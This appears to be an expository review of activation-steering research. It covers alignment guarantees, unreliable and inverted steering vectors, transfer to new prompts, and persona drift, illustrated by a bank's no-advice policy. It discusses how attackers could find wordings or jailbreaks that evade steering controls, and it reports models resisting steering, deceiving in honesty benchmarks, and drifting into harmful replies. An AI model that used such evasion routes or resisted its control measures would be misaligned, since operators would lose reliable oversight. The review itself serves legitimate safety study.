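Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, turn the S-curve into a lower bound. A scoring function labels each answer aligned or misaligned, and B is the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Their proof gives

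B ≥ tanh(Δλα/2 + artanh B₀)

where B₀ is the value without steering. Since tanh(x/2) = 2σ(x) − 1, this is the logistic model again:

P(aligned) ≥ σ(z + Δλα)

The paper's theorem statement omits the division by 2 derived in its proof, which makes the effect of steering look twice as strong as it does in the proof.

The result depends on two assumptions about the query. First, the change in the final activation is proportional to the steering strength α, with constant λ. Second, this change raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least Δ per unit of the change's magnitude. Each aligned answer's score then rises by at least Δλα relative to each misaligned one, so the odds of an aligned answer grow by a factor of at least e^(Δλα). For longer answers, both assumptions have to hold at every token.

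If these assumptions hold, the probability of an aligned answer approaches 1 as α increases. For any adversarial prompt, a large enough α therefore brings that probability as close to 1 as desired, which is what the paper means by guaranteed alignment. The paper contrasts this with alignment by prompting, which a long enough adversarial prompt can undo, according to earlier theoretical work by the same researchers.

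### Why helpfulness falls with the square of the strength

A second theorem covers questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. It assumes that the vector adds random noise to the scores of the likely answers, so that some wrong answers gain on the correct one and others lose.

Suppose that the correct answer has a probability of 0.8 and two wrong ones have 0.1 each. Steering raises the score of one wrong answer by s relative to the correct one and lowers the other by s. The new probability is

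P(correct) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1(e^s + e^(−s)))

For small s, e^s + e^(−s) is about 2 + s². The linear terms cancel, so the correct answer's loss of probability grows with the square of s, which is proportional to the steering strength. The loss is 0.0008 at s = 0.1 and four times as much, 0.0032, at s = 0.2. The linear terms don't cancel for the steered behaviour, because the vector makes all aligned answers more likely at once. For an input with z = −1 and k = 1, the probability of refusal rises by 0.02 at α = 0.1 and by 0.04 at α = 0.2. Weak steering should therefore increase the steered behaviour much more than it reduces correct answers, except on inputs with a very negative z, where the steered behaviour also increases slowly at first.

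The theorem gives only an upper limit on helpfulness, and that limit is loose at α = 0, so it can show that large vectors reduce helpfulness but not that small ones preserve it. The limit holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers. That probability is 80% for ten answers and 50% for a four-way multiple-choice question.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derive a quadratic effect, using a different argument. A perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. A small amount of steering in any direction therefore raises cross-entropy in proportion to the square of the steering strength, α. On a million tokens of web text, the cross-entropy of the models they tested was U-shaped around α = 0, as this argument predicts.

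### How the experiments bear on the guarantee

Wolf and colleagues used vectors made from 128 pairs of statements to steer the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and the chat version towards them. They ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The average of B over 100 harmful instructions or 100 racist statements followed a curve like the theorem's, and in Llama 2 a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the average. The same vectors lowered the probability of correct answers in law, genetics and computer science roughly quadratically. Wolf and colleagues judged the loss at a strength of 2.5 "still not too great". Programming performance also peaked near zero steering strength.

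The experiments support the shape of both curves for averages, but they are much weaker evidence for the guarantee, which concerns single queries. For harmful instructions, the researchers used greedy decoding, so each instruction switches from one response to the other at its own threshold strength. They explain that their curve is smooth because it averages over these thresholds, which vary across instructions. The margin Δ must hold for the least favourable pair of answers, but they estimated it from the average separation on three harmful instructions per model. They also chose the "good" and "bad" tokens by comparing the model's top tokens with and without steering, which makes some separation almost inevitable.

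The strength the guarantee requires is also very uncertain. To raise refusals from 5% to 99.7%, the log-odds must increase by about 8.75. Wolf and colleagues' direct estimates put Δλ between 0.1 and 0.4, so the bank would need a strength between about 22 and 88. With the steeper curves fitted to their averages, it would need a strength between about 1.5 and 9. Wolf and colleagues estimate that the loss of helpfulness becomes strong somewhere between 1 and 10.

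A larger vector doesn't always help, either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that at very large strengths the output of a standard transformer no longer depends on the prompt. Such a model normalises the final activation, rescaling its numbers to a standard size, before it computes the scores. If h = (1.5, 2) and v = (2, −1), then at α = 100 the sum is (201.5, −98), which points in almost the same direction as v alone, so h has almost no effect after rescaling. The probability of refusal then approaches a value set by the vector, and the proof does not guarantee that this value is 1. Normalisation also limits how far the final activation can move, so Wolf and colleagues' assumption of proportional growth, which they restrict to small coefficients, must fail at some strength.

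The few tokens that dominate at such strengths tend to be words about the concept. At α = 200, steering towards lying made "absurd", "thieves" and "truth" likely, and steering towards mathematics did the same for "algebra" and "Pythagorean". Steering towards declining investment advice might similarly favour words about advice.

Wolf and colleagues also prove a more realistic version of their theorem, in which the vector may rank a few unlikely answers wrongly. This version subtracts an error term from the bound and holds only below a certain steering strength, because the misranked answers may gain probability as the vector grows. The operator therefore cannot always reach the desired level of compliance by adding more of the vector.

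The theorem therefore gives a guarantee for a query that meets its conditions, at a strength chosen for that query. Enforcing a policy on all inputs requires a single strength, or a rule for choosing one, that works for every wording. The bank would have to know the lowest z and the smallest Δλ among all the messages a customer might send, and the theorem doesn't bound either. An attacker can look for wordings with a lower z, or for ones where the vector favours a prohibited answer. The bank could raise the strength for such a message only after recognising it, which requires a separate detector with errors of its own.

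### Different vectors with the same effect

A successful test of the behaviour doesn't show that an operator's steering vector represents the concept "decline to advise this customer". If the vector did represent that concept, the operator would have some reason to expect it to work on new wordings.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the gap between the refusing and complying scores is their sum. The vector (2, −1) then has a sensitivity of 2 − 1 = 1. The vector (−3, 4) also has a sensitivity of 1, although it points in nearly the opposite direction. An operator can't tell from the refusals which of the two vectors is in use.

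Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a similar result for all of a model's output scores together. For small strengths α, steering with a vector v changes the scores by approximately αJv, where J, the Jacobian, is a table of how strongly each score responds to each number in the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true for any multiple of v₀, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent.

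The result assumes that the linear approximation holds and that a researcher can read and change activations at only one layer. It also assumes that the model responds smoothly, and to at least some directions, and that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait. The rank of J, which is the number of independent directions that affect the scores, must be smaller than the number of dimensions in the activation, and there must be no further constraint on the vector, such as sparsity. J also changes from prompt to prompt, which the proof does not account for. For two vectors to be equivalent on every prompt, v₀ must have no effect on the scores on any prompt.

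Venkatesh and Kurapath tested steering on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to each steering vector and compared the outputs on 100 prompts. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. They also made steering vectors by two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54), but their outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This comparison did not include the unsteered model, so the result would look the same if neither vector had much effect.

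Other measurements suggest that the vectors were not fully equivalent. When the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it often changed the next-token scores about as much as steering did (distances of 41 and 44 for formality in Qwen). In a test with several kinds of prompt, the difference for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which the authors attribute to noisy classifiers. They also inferred the size of the ignored space from how little the activations vary in most directions, but acknowledge that they didn't verify this link. A direction with little variation could still affect the output.

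The experiments therefore show that quite different vectors can get similar scores from a coarse classifier. This result is weaker than the theorem, but it still matters to an operator. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that steering can still work, and call the limitation "representational, not functional". For the bank, a vector that passes its tests might encode a refusal to advise, a general reluctance to discuss money or a cautious tone. All three could produce the same refusals on the test questions. But a customer who asks what an index fund is should get an answer, and a vector that encodes reluctance to discuss money might prevent that.

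## How much the effect varies between similar inputs

Inputs can differ in z, their starting tendency to refuse, and in k, their sensitivity to steering. More steering can overcome a low z, but if k is negative, it makes refusal less likely. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured how k varies under the easiest conditions for steering, where the test questions come from the same set as the questions used to make the vector.

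### Measuring the effect on each question

Tan and colleagues applied the mean-difference method of Panickssery and colleagues to 40 datasets instead of seven behaviours. Most datasets each contain 1,000 multiple-choice questions, written by a language model, about a chatbot's character and opinions, such as whether it accepts correction or prefers quick rewards. The researchers used 400 questions to make the vector, 100 to choose the layer and 500 for the test. They tested two chat models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion.

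For each question, they took the score of the wanted answer's letter and subtracted the score of the other letter. This gap, m, is the log-odds of the wanted answer if the model can choose only between the two letters. They measured it at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the question's steerability, which is an estimate of k. Because the strengths are evenly spaced around zero, the slope is

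steerability = Σ α·m(α) / Σ α²

Suppose that m is −2.6, −2.1, −1.4, −1.0, −0.6, 0.0 and 0.4 as the strength rises from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Both sums are then 7, so the steerability is 1, and each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 2.7. With a steerability of −0.5, each unit would reduce those odds by about 40%.

For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between questions and was negative for some of them. Behaviours with a high median usually had a single cluster of questions around it, while those with a low median more often had two separate clusters, sometimes with one below zero. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Judging by the median, some behaviours barely responded to steering. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets for these behaviours may have been too small or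 too low in quality, that the model may not represent the behaviour as a direction, or that it may represent what people regard as one behaviour as several.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though the models differ in size and training. A behaviour that is hard to steer in one model may therefore be hard to steer in another, although two models are a small sample.

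Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues ran a similar test on 36 of these multiple-choice datasets in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), using the same Llama model and comparing a steering strength of 1 with no steering. Steering moved the model away from the intended behaviour on about a third of all questions. The share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst, the share expected from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

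A move in the wrong direction doesn't have to change the answer. If m falls from 4 to 3.5, the probability of the wanted answer falls only from 98.2% to 97.1%. The vector made the wanted answer less likely for a third of the questions, but this doesn't mean that a third of the steered answers were wrong.

### Biases from answer letters and wording

Some of the variation comes from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues found that steerability often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B. Steering worked better when the desired answer was B in a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A in one about self-awareness. Many of the personality questions have "Yes" and "No" as their answers, and steering tended to work better towards "Yes".

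The researchers tried to prevent this by making A the wanted answer in half of the training examples and B in the other half, and they balanced "Yes" and "No" in the same way. Balancing keeps a preference for one letter out of the average difference, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting vector works equally well for both letters. Suppose the steerability is 2 when the wanted answer is A and −1 when it is B. The average in a balanced test is 0.5, which looks like a modest success even though steering moves the model away from the wanted answer on half of the questions.

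The effect of a bias in k grows with the steering strength, so subtracting a constant from the letter's score can't remove it. A constant can correct the familiar tendency of language models to favour a particular letter whatever the question, because that tendency affects z.

Similar biases could affect ordinary questions from a bank's customers, which don't come with answers labelled A and B. For example, "Is it a mistake to keep my savings in cash?" and "Is it fine to keep my savings in cash?" ask for the same forbidden advice, but a vector might work better on one simply because only one of them would naturally be answered with "Yes". Tan and colleagues think other biases are likely, and in many of their datasets the letters and the wording left most of the variation unexplained.

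### What the training examples predict

The variation would matter less if operators could tell in advance which behaviours can be steered reliably. Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that help to predict this.

Directional agreement measures how closely the difference within each training pair points in the same direction as the average difference. As an example, suppose two datasets have two pairs each:

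| Dataset | Differences within the pairs | Average difference | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −1) and (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 0.99 and 0.95 |
| Second | (4, −5) and (0, 3) | (2, −1) | 0.91 and −0.45 |

Both datasets produce the same steering vector, but in the second, the vector points partly away from the difference within one of the pairs. In the six most steerable of the 36 real datasets, the individual differences were closely aligned with the steering vector. In the six least steerable, they were scattered, and some were perpendicular to it.

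Separability measures how far apart examples of wanted and unwanted answers are along the steering direction, relative to their spread. If the two groups' averages are at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25, the groups hardly overlap. If the standard deviation is 1 and each group is normally distributed, about 16% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Datasets with better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

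More training data would probably not have helped much. With 200 to 500 training examples, vectors made from different samples of the same dataset were almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.99), so a noisy estimate of the average does not explain why a third of the questions moved the wrong way. With 5 to 30 examples, the vectors varied a lot, which weakens the argument that steering needs very little data.

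Braun and colleagues also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, with or without instructions, worked examples and an answer already filled in. All seven had an effect in the right direction on average, and none was clearly better than the others. But the cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were nearly perpendicular. This fits Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof that behaviour alone doesn't identify a steering vector.

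Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), attributes the unreliability to a mismatch between a constant shift and behaviours that the model often represents in a non-linear way. The correlations are consistent with this, but they don't rule out poor questions or datasets that mix several behaviours, which would also scatter the differences. Whatever the cause, the two measures are useful to an operator because they need only the training activations. The bank could drop an unpromising vector before testing it on any text. But both measures describe a whole dataset, so the bank can't use them to predict which customer's question the vector will steer the wrong way.

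### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

Good separation doesn't guarantee that adding a vector has the intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that detect a concept very well but make it less common in the output when added. They call these inverted steering vectors.

The researchers looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several heads, and each head outputs its own vector. The researchers made mean-difference vectors for the heads of Qwen 2.5 14B, Gemma 3 12B and Olmo 3 7B for five concepts: accepting correction, seeking wealth, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. They kept only the heads that separated the examples well, then steered each one at more than 40 strengths and discarded the strengths that broke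 the model's answers.

Each of the 15 combinations of model and concept had at least three inverted vectors, which were selected on one set of questions and confirmed on another. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen scored a wealth-seeking text above a contrasting one in 97% of random pairs, but every increase in its steering strength made the model's answers less wealth-seeking on average.

To see how this can happen, let r be a head's output and μ its vector. After steering, the head's own detection score is

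μ·(r + αμ) = μ·r + α‖μ‖²

The score always rises with α, so the concept appears to be present in that head. Torop and colleagues also measured other good detectors in later layers. A normal vector usually raised those detectors' scores, whereas an inverted one lowered them. They call this pattern a diagnostic sign and don't claim it explains the inversion. It identified inverted vectors fairly well. The average response of the later heads had the right sign for 81% of the 90 vectors they examined, and measuring it doesn't require the model to generate text.

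They used this sign to correct Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads with the best detection scores. Flipping the vectors that appeared to be inverted improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. In Gemma, the original method did nothing when set to increase truthfulness, and raised the truthfulness score from 0.71 to 0.75 when set to reduce it. After the flips, the score was 0.82 when the method was set to increase truthfulness and 0.65 when it was set to reduce it. The three experiments that didn't improve were all on Qwen.

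Differences in method may explain why this seems to conflict with the finding that separation predicts success. Braun and colleagues studied one layer's full activation in one model, while Torop and colleagues searched hundreds of individual heads for the clearest reversals. Torop and colleagues don't report what share of all good detectors is inverted, but the gains from flipping suggest that it is large enough to matter.

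Inverted vectors are easier to detect and correct than individual questions that move the wrong way. The reversal is consistent on average, so a test on a modest number of questions reveals it, and changing the vector's sign corrects it. But inverted vectors are more dangerous for an operator who relies on detection alone. Suppose the bank limits the score of a probe that recognises investment advice, as in *LiSeCo*, and the probe's direction is inverted. Each correction would then satisfy the constraint on the activation but make advice more likely. The constraints that Cheng and Amo Alonso tested did move the text the right way, but they had to test the text itself to establish that.

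### How a refusal vector acts inside the model

Refusal is probably one of the better cases for steering. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal vectors take effect in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They made each vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding a vector made the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer harmful ones.

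They treated each model as a network of components joined by connections, and estimated how much of the steering effect each connection carries. Then they steered the model while holding all but the most important connections at their unsteered values. If full steering raises the gap between the steered and unsteered next token from −2 to 8, and this reduced network raises it to 6.5, the network recovers 8.5 of 10 points, or 85%. Recovering 85% took about 10% of the connections in Gemma, 11% in Llama and 8% in Qwen. The remaining connections recovered almost nothing by themselves.

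Vectors from three training methods worked through mostly the same connections in Gemma and Llama. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The set found for one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. This overlap helps explain how different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour. A vector also kept most of its effect when 85% to 96% of its numbers were set to zero.

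An attention head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and transfers information from them. Refusal steering acted almost entirely on the transferred information. When the researchers fixed every head's token selection at its unsteered value, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. This may mean that the vector adds a tendency to refuse without changing how the model interprets the request. If so, it would not help the bank's assistant distinguish a request for advice from a question about what a fund is.

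The study's evidence on reliability is limited because the researchers traced only cases in which steering had changed the response from refusal to compliance or the reverse. Their results explain how refusal steering works when it succeeds, but its failures could have several other causes. Finding a shared set of connections for refusal in general also doesn't show that the model has a set for a single written rule.

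### One vector with four effects

Most of these explanations assume that a steering vector's direction represents a concept and that its length represents the concept's strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both assumptions. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing text with a negative tone. He also trained two vectors that steer towards separate tasks but, when added together, steer towards a third, unrelated one.

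A model can respond in this way because its later layers are not linear. Take the function

f(x) = max(0, x − 2) − 2·max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 4)

The function f(x) is zero for x up to 2, rises to 1 at x = 3, and is zero again from 4 upwards. A few simple neurons can compute it. If x is the steering strength, a behaviour that depends on f appears at a strength of 3 and disappears at 4. The formula σ(z + kα) with a constant k cannot produce this pattern.

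Hewitt found these vectors by optimising for this outcome, so his experiments show that such vectors exist but not that they are common. One objection is that his vectors are unnatural, whereas averages of real activations correspond to real concepts. He replies that an average in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and that trained vectors often steer better than averages do. He invites those who disagree to define "natural" in a way that excludes his counterexamples. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

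The objection has some force in practice. Hewitt's note doesn't contradict the measurements, which a logistic curve fits quite well for the average effect of ordinary vectors at moderate strengths. But it does undermine using the linear representation hypothesis to argue that untested settings are safe. If the bank tests its vector at strengths of 2 and 4, it can't assume that the effect at 3 will fall somewhere in between. Testing the vectors for two rules separately also doesn't show how they will behave when added together.

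### Recovery from steering in mid-answer

Even when a vector changes the start of an answer, its effect may not last. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards content irrelevant to their task. Sometimes the model broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the task while the steering was still active. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 did this in 3.8% of cases. The conference abstract reports a rate under 1% for the smaller models, while the later version reports only that they did it less often.

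The researchers steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many simpler components. They identified 26 features linked to recovery. Switching these off reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%, so most of the behaviour must have other causes. Adding certain prompts made recovery four times as frequent, so the text of a conversation can influence how well a vector works.

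McKenzie and colleagues point out that this resistance could protect a model against someone tampering with its activations, but could also interfere with steering for safety. How often it would affect a refusal vector is unknown. A refusal is a plausible reply to many requests, so it may trigger less resistance than a sudden change of subject. Still, 3.8% is more than ten times the 0.3% limit that the bank could establish with 1,000 clean tests. The difference between the large model and the smaller ones is also a reason for caution, because most steering experiments use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

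### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

A multiple-choice test would miss this kind of recovery because it looks at only one token. Tan et al. and Braun et al. both recorded the scores of two answer options at a single position, which makes it possible to measure a small change on each of thousands of questions without a judge. But a content policy usually applies to written answers, and results on these can differ from multiple-choice results for several reasons.

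A model has many opportunities to break a rule in a written answer. Suppose steering reduces the chance that any one sentence contains a recommendation from 5% to 2%. If the sentences are independent, the chance of at least one recommendation in a ten-sentence answer falls from 40% to 18%. A test of a single choice would show the drop from 5% to 2%, which looks much better.

The score gap also compares only the tokens A and B. Steering could raise the score of A relative to B while making both so unlikely that the model would write neither in free text. Torop and colleagues guarded against this by discarding strengths at which invalid answers became more common. For written answers, they gave broken text the worst possible score so that it could not count as success.

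Multiple-choice tests can also make steering look worse than it is. Bias towards the letter A has no direct equivalent in a conversation, so some of the variation that Tan and colleagues measured may be specific to the format. Panickssery and colleagues found that their sycophancy vector worked better in written answers than on multiple-choice questions.

Simple tests probably overstate how well steering works. Braun writes that methods that succeed in multiple-choice and other simplified settings show clear limitations when evaluated more thoroughly. Braun, Tan and others add in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) that researchers often test a new method only on datasets made for it, which makes results hard to compare. Tan and colleagues list the multiple-choice format among the limitations of their study. But Torop and colleagues also found inverted vectors with written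 answers, so these are not an artefact of the format. None of these studies measured, request by request, how often steering makes a written answer less likely to comply with a policy.

### What an average gain means for a single request

For the vectors and questions that Tan and colleagues tested, steering can improve the average result without improving every result. For example, suppose the bank's assistant refuses requests for advice 73% of the time without steering (z = 1), and that k is 1 for most requests and −0.5 for the rest. The table shows how often the assistant would give advice, using the average and lowest shares of wrong-way questions from Braun and colleagues.

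| Share of requests with negative k | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| 3% | 27% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| One third | 27% | 20% | 25% | 32% |

If a third of requests move the wrong way, moderate steering improves the average a little, and strong steering makes it worse than no steering. If only 3% do, the average improves greatly, but the violation rate never falls much below 3%. As the steering strength α rises, the violation rate approaches the share of requests with a negative k, and almost all the remaining violations come from those requests. The operator can't remove them by increasing α, and a customer who finds a wording with a negative k will usually get advice.

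The values of z and k are invented, and the shares come from personality questions put to a small model from 2023. The share for a good refusal vector could be far lower. The bank would have to measure it by sampling several answers to each request, with and without steering, and counting the requests on which steering did harm, rather than relying only on an average over the test set.

This is practical for large effects. If steering raises the chance of advice on one request from 27% to 50%, the bank will usually detect the increase with 100 answers under each condition. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, it would need about 2,300 answers to that request under each condition.

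## Whether steering holds when prompts, topics, languages and conversations change

The multiple-choice studies made and tested each vector on the same kind of question. But a bank's customers add their own instructions, raise subjects missing from the training examples, write in other languages and continue a conversation for twenty messages. Any of these changes can alter an input's starting tendency z, its sensitivity k or both, and a test on the original kind of question can't detect that.

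### Changed system and user prompts

Tan and colleagues ran a second experiment on their 40 datasets, keeping the questions but changing the text around them. They added an instruction to show more or less of the target behaviour, such as believing that no human is watching the model. The instruction either replaced the default system prompt or came before the question in the user's message. In some tests, they made the vector with ordinary prompts and applied it to the altered user messages. In others, they made it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it where the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

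They measure transfer by relative steerability:

relative steerability = (slope of the transferred vector in the new setting) / (slope of a vector made in the new setting)

Suppose the bank makes its vector from ordinary questions, and customers then begin their messages with "Act as my personal financial adviser". If the old vector has a slope of 1.2 on these messages and a vector made from such messages has a slope of 1.5, the relative steerability is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, meaning the old vector steers the model 80% as strongly as the new one.

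Behaviours that responded well to steering under ordinary prompts mostly also responded well when the prompts changed. The rank correlation between the slopes in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5, which is fairly good given that the added instructions often directly opposed the vector. But the slopes were smaller on average after the change, especially for Qwen, and the vectors transferred badly for several behaviours. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much the slopes shrank. If every slope had halved, the correlation would still be 1, but the bank would need twice the steering strength for the same change in log-odds.

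Datasets in which the effect of steering varied widely between questions under ordinary prompts also tended to show wide variation under changed prompts. The correlation was 0.54 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

An operator can easily misread relative steerability, which describes the vector, as a measure of compliance. Suppose the customers' new opening line lowers z from 1 to −2 and k only from 1 to 0.8. At α = 2, the probability of refusal falls from σ(1 + 2) = 95% to σ(−2 + 1.6) = 40%, although the vector keeps 80% of its effect. The bank would have to raise α to about 6.2 to get back to 95%.

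The ratio can also hide a general loss of control. If no vector works well in the new setting, the transferred vector may have a slope of 0.4 and the one made for that setting a slope of 0.5, which again gives a ratio of 0.8. When Tan and colleagues analysed what predicts relative steerability, they left out settings where the slope was below 0.25, because dividing by such a small number mostly produces noise. That is reasonable for studying transfer, but it excludes the settings where, for an operator, steering has failed.

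### Why transfer depends on how the model already behaves

Steering transferred better between settings where the unsteered model behaved similarly. Relative steerability tended to be lower when the two settings differed more in the unsteered score gap m, with a correlation of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. These correlations are weak, so much of the variation has other causes.

A plausible reason is that similar behaviour indicates similar activations, and a vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to. Tan and colleagues note that a smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. A vector's success on familiar inputs is therefore evidence only that a single direction represents the concept near those inputs. Expecting the vector to work on very different inputs requires the stronger assumption that the same direction represents the concept everywhere.

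Tan and colleagues point out that this pattern is inconvenient for a policy meant to change behaviour. An operator needs steering most where the unsteered model would break the rule. A jailbreak by definition makes the unsteered model behave differently, so a vector made from ordinary requests is likely to transfer less well to it. The bank could add jailbreaks to its training examples, but only the ones it knows about.

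### New tasks and situations

Changing the instructions doesn't change the subject of the question. Some newer tests apply a steering vector to a completely different task, and several of the results are good.

*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) uses vectors that represent a language and are meant to help a model do tasks in it. Vectors made from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 73.6 to 77.0, while vectors made from the mathematics questions themselves raised it to 76.5. Transfer from mathematics to XNLI was just as good, but results with a second set of mathematics questions were more variable. The vectors in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025), however, worked best when the test data closely resembled the training data. When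 it didn't, they fell slightly behind a machine-translation baseline on some tasks.

Honesty is closer to what a policy might require. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made an honesty vector for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 from only 50 scenarios. In each scenario, the system prompt gave the model a role and described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asked about the mistake. The system prompt had two versions, one telling the model to report truthfully and the other telling it to deflect.

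They tested two selective methods, which measure how far each token's activation lies along the honesty direction and change it only if it falls below a boundary. If the boundary is 0 and honest answers average 3, both methods leave an activation at 1 unchanged. The first method can move an activation at −2 to 3, the honest average. The second can reflect it across the boundary to 2, so this method barely moves activations just below the boundary.

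On MASK, a benchmark in which instructions push the model to lie, the same vector raised the honesty score from 54% to 81% with the first method and 76% with the second. In the game Among Us, where two impostors deceive the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the first method and 80% with the second. Both improvements also appeared on Qwen3.6-27B. The vector also worked on models that further training had made less honest.

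These are large gains in settings quite unlike the training scenarios. The win rate is an indirect measure, though, because impostors who play badly also lose. Honesty is a broad trait, so a model may well represent it in a general way. There is less reason to expect this of a narrow rule about investment advice.

The boundary transferred less well than the direction. On Llama, activations for ordinary questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, so the first method steered text that wasn't dishonest and reduced the model's general capability. Similarly, a bank that learned its boundary from conversations about investments might unnecessarily steer an answer about a lost card.

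Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, found a similar loss when they used activations to detect invented facts. Their best detector using directions learned on question-answering was right about 94% of the time on questions of that kind. When they transferred the directions to a more general set of answers, accuracy fell to about 84%, and the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.94 to about 0.72. The two sets also differ in composition, so transfer may not explain the whole drop.

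### How a model drifts in a long conversation

A conversation can change a model's behaviour even if nobody intends it to. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its average activation for each one. They then subtracted the average over all the fully played characters from the model's normal activation to get a direction they call the Assistant Axis. A high position along this axis means the model is behaving like its usual helpful self.

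They then had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their normal position during coding and writing tasks, but drifted towards the role-playing end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position on the axis, so a single message can matter more than the length of the conversation. A bank's assistant might stay near its normal position through a long discussion of fees, then drift when a customer describes being overwhelmed by debt.

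Drift doesn't always lead to harmful answers. In another test, the researchers asked the model to play a character and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the harmful request, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The character also mattered, since a demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel even though both were at similar distances from the assistant end.

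### A limit on drift along one direction

Lu and colleagues counter drift with activation capping, which despite its name sets a minimum. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted position, the software replaces each activation h with

h' = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is 2.2 and τ is 3, the formula adds 0.8v, which raises h·v to exactly 3. If h·v is already above 3, the formula adds nothing. This is the same correction that Cheng and Amo Alonso derived for a linear probe, with only a lower limit. It therefore gives the same guarantee about activations and, again, no guarantee about the text.

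The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which is close to the model's normal average. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, so they capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 jailbreak prompts that ask the model to adopt a harmful character. It did not lower performance on instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics or emotional intelligence, and certain settings slightly improved scores on some of these benchmarks.

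The remaining rate is high. Without steering, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave between 26% and 35%. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the threshold based on results on this kind of prompt and these benchmarks, so the figures probably overstate the method's effect a little.

The 60% figure comes from jailbreak prompts, while the evidence on long conversations consists of case studies. In one, Llama came to encourage suicidal thoughts while talking with a simulated user in emotional distress, and capping mitigated this. The case studies show that capping can help in a long conversation, but not how often it does.

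When the researchers steered towards the assistant end by adding a vector, the models usually gave a harmless answer rather than refusing. For example, a steered model suggested a boycott where the unsteered model had suggested sabotage. A harmless answer is often better than a refusal, but a policy that prescribes a particular response would need something more specific.

### Steering over many turns

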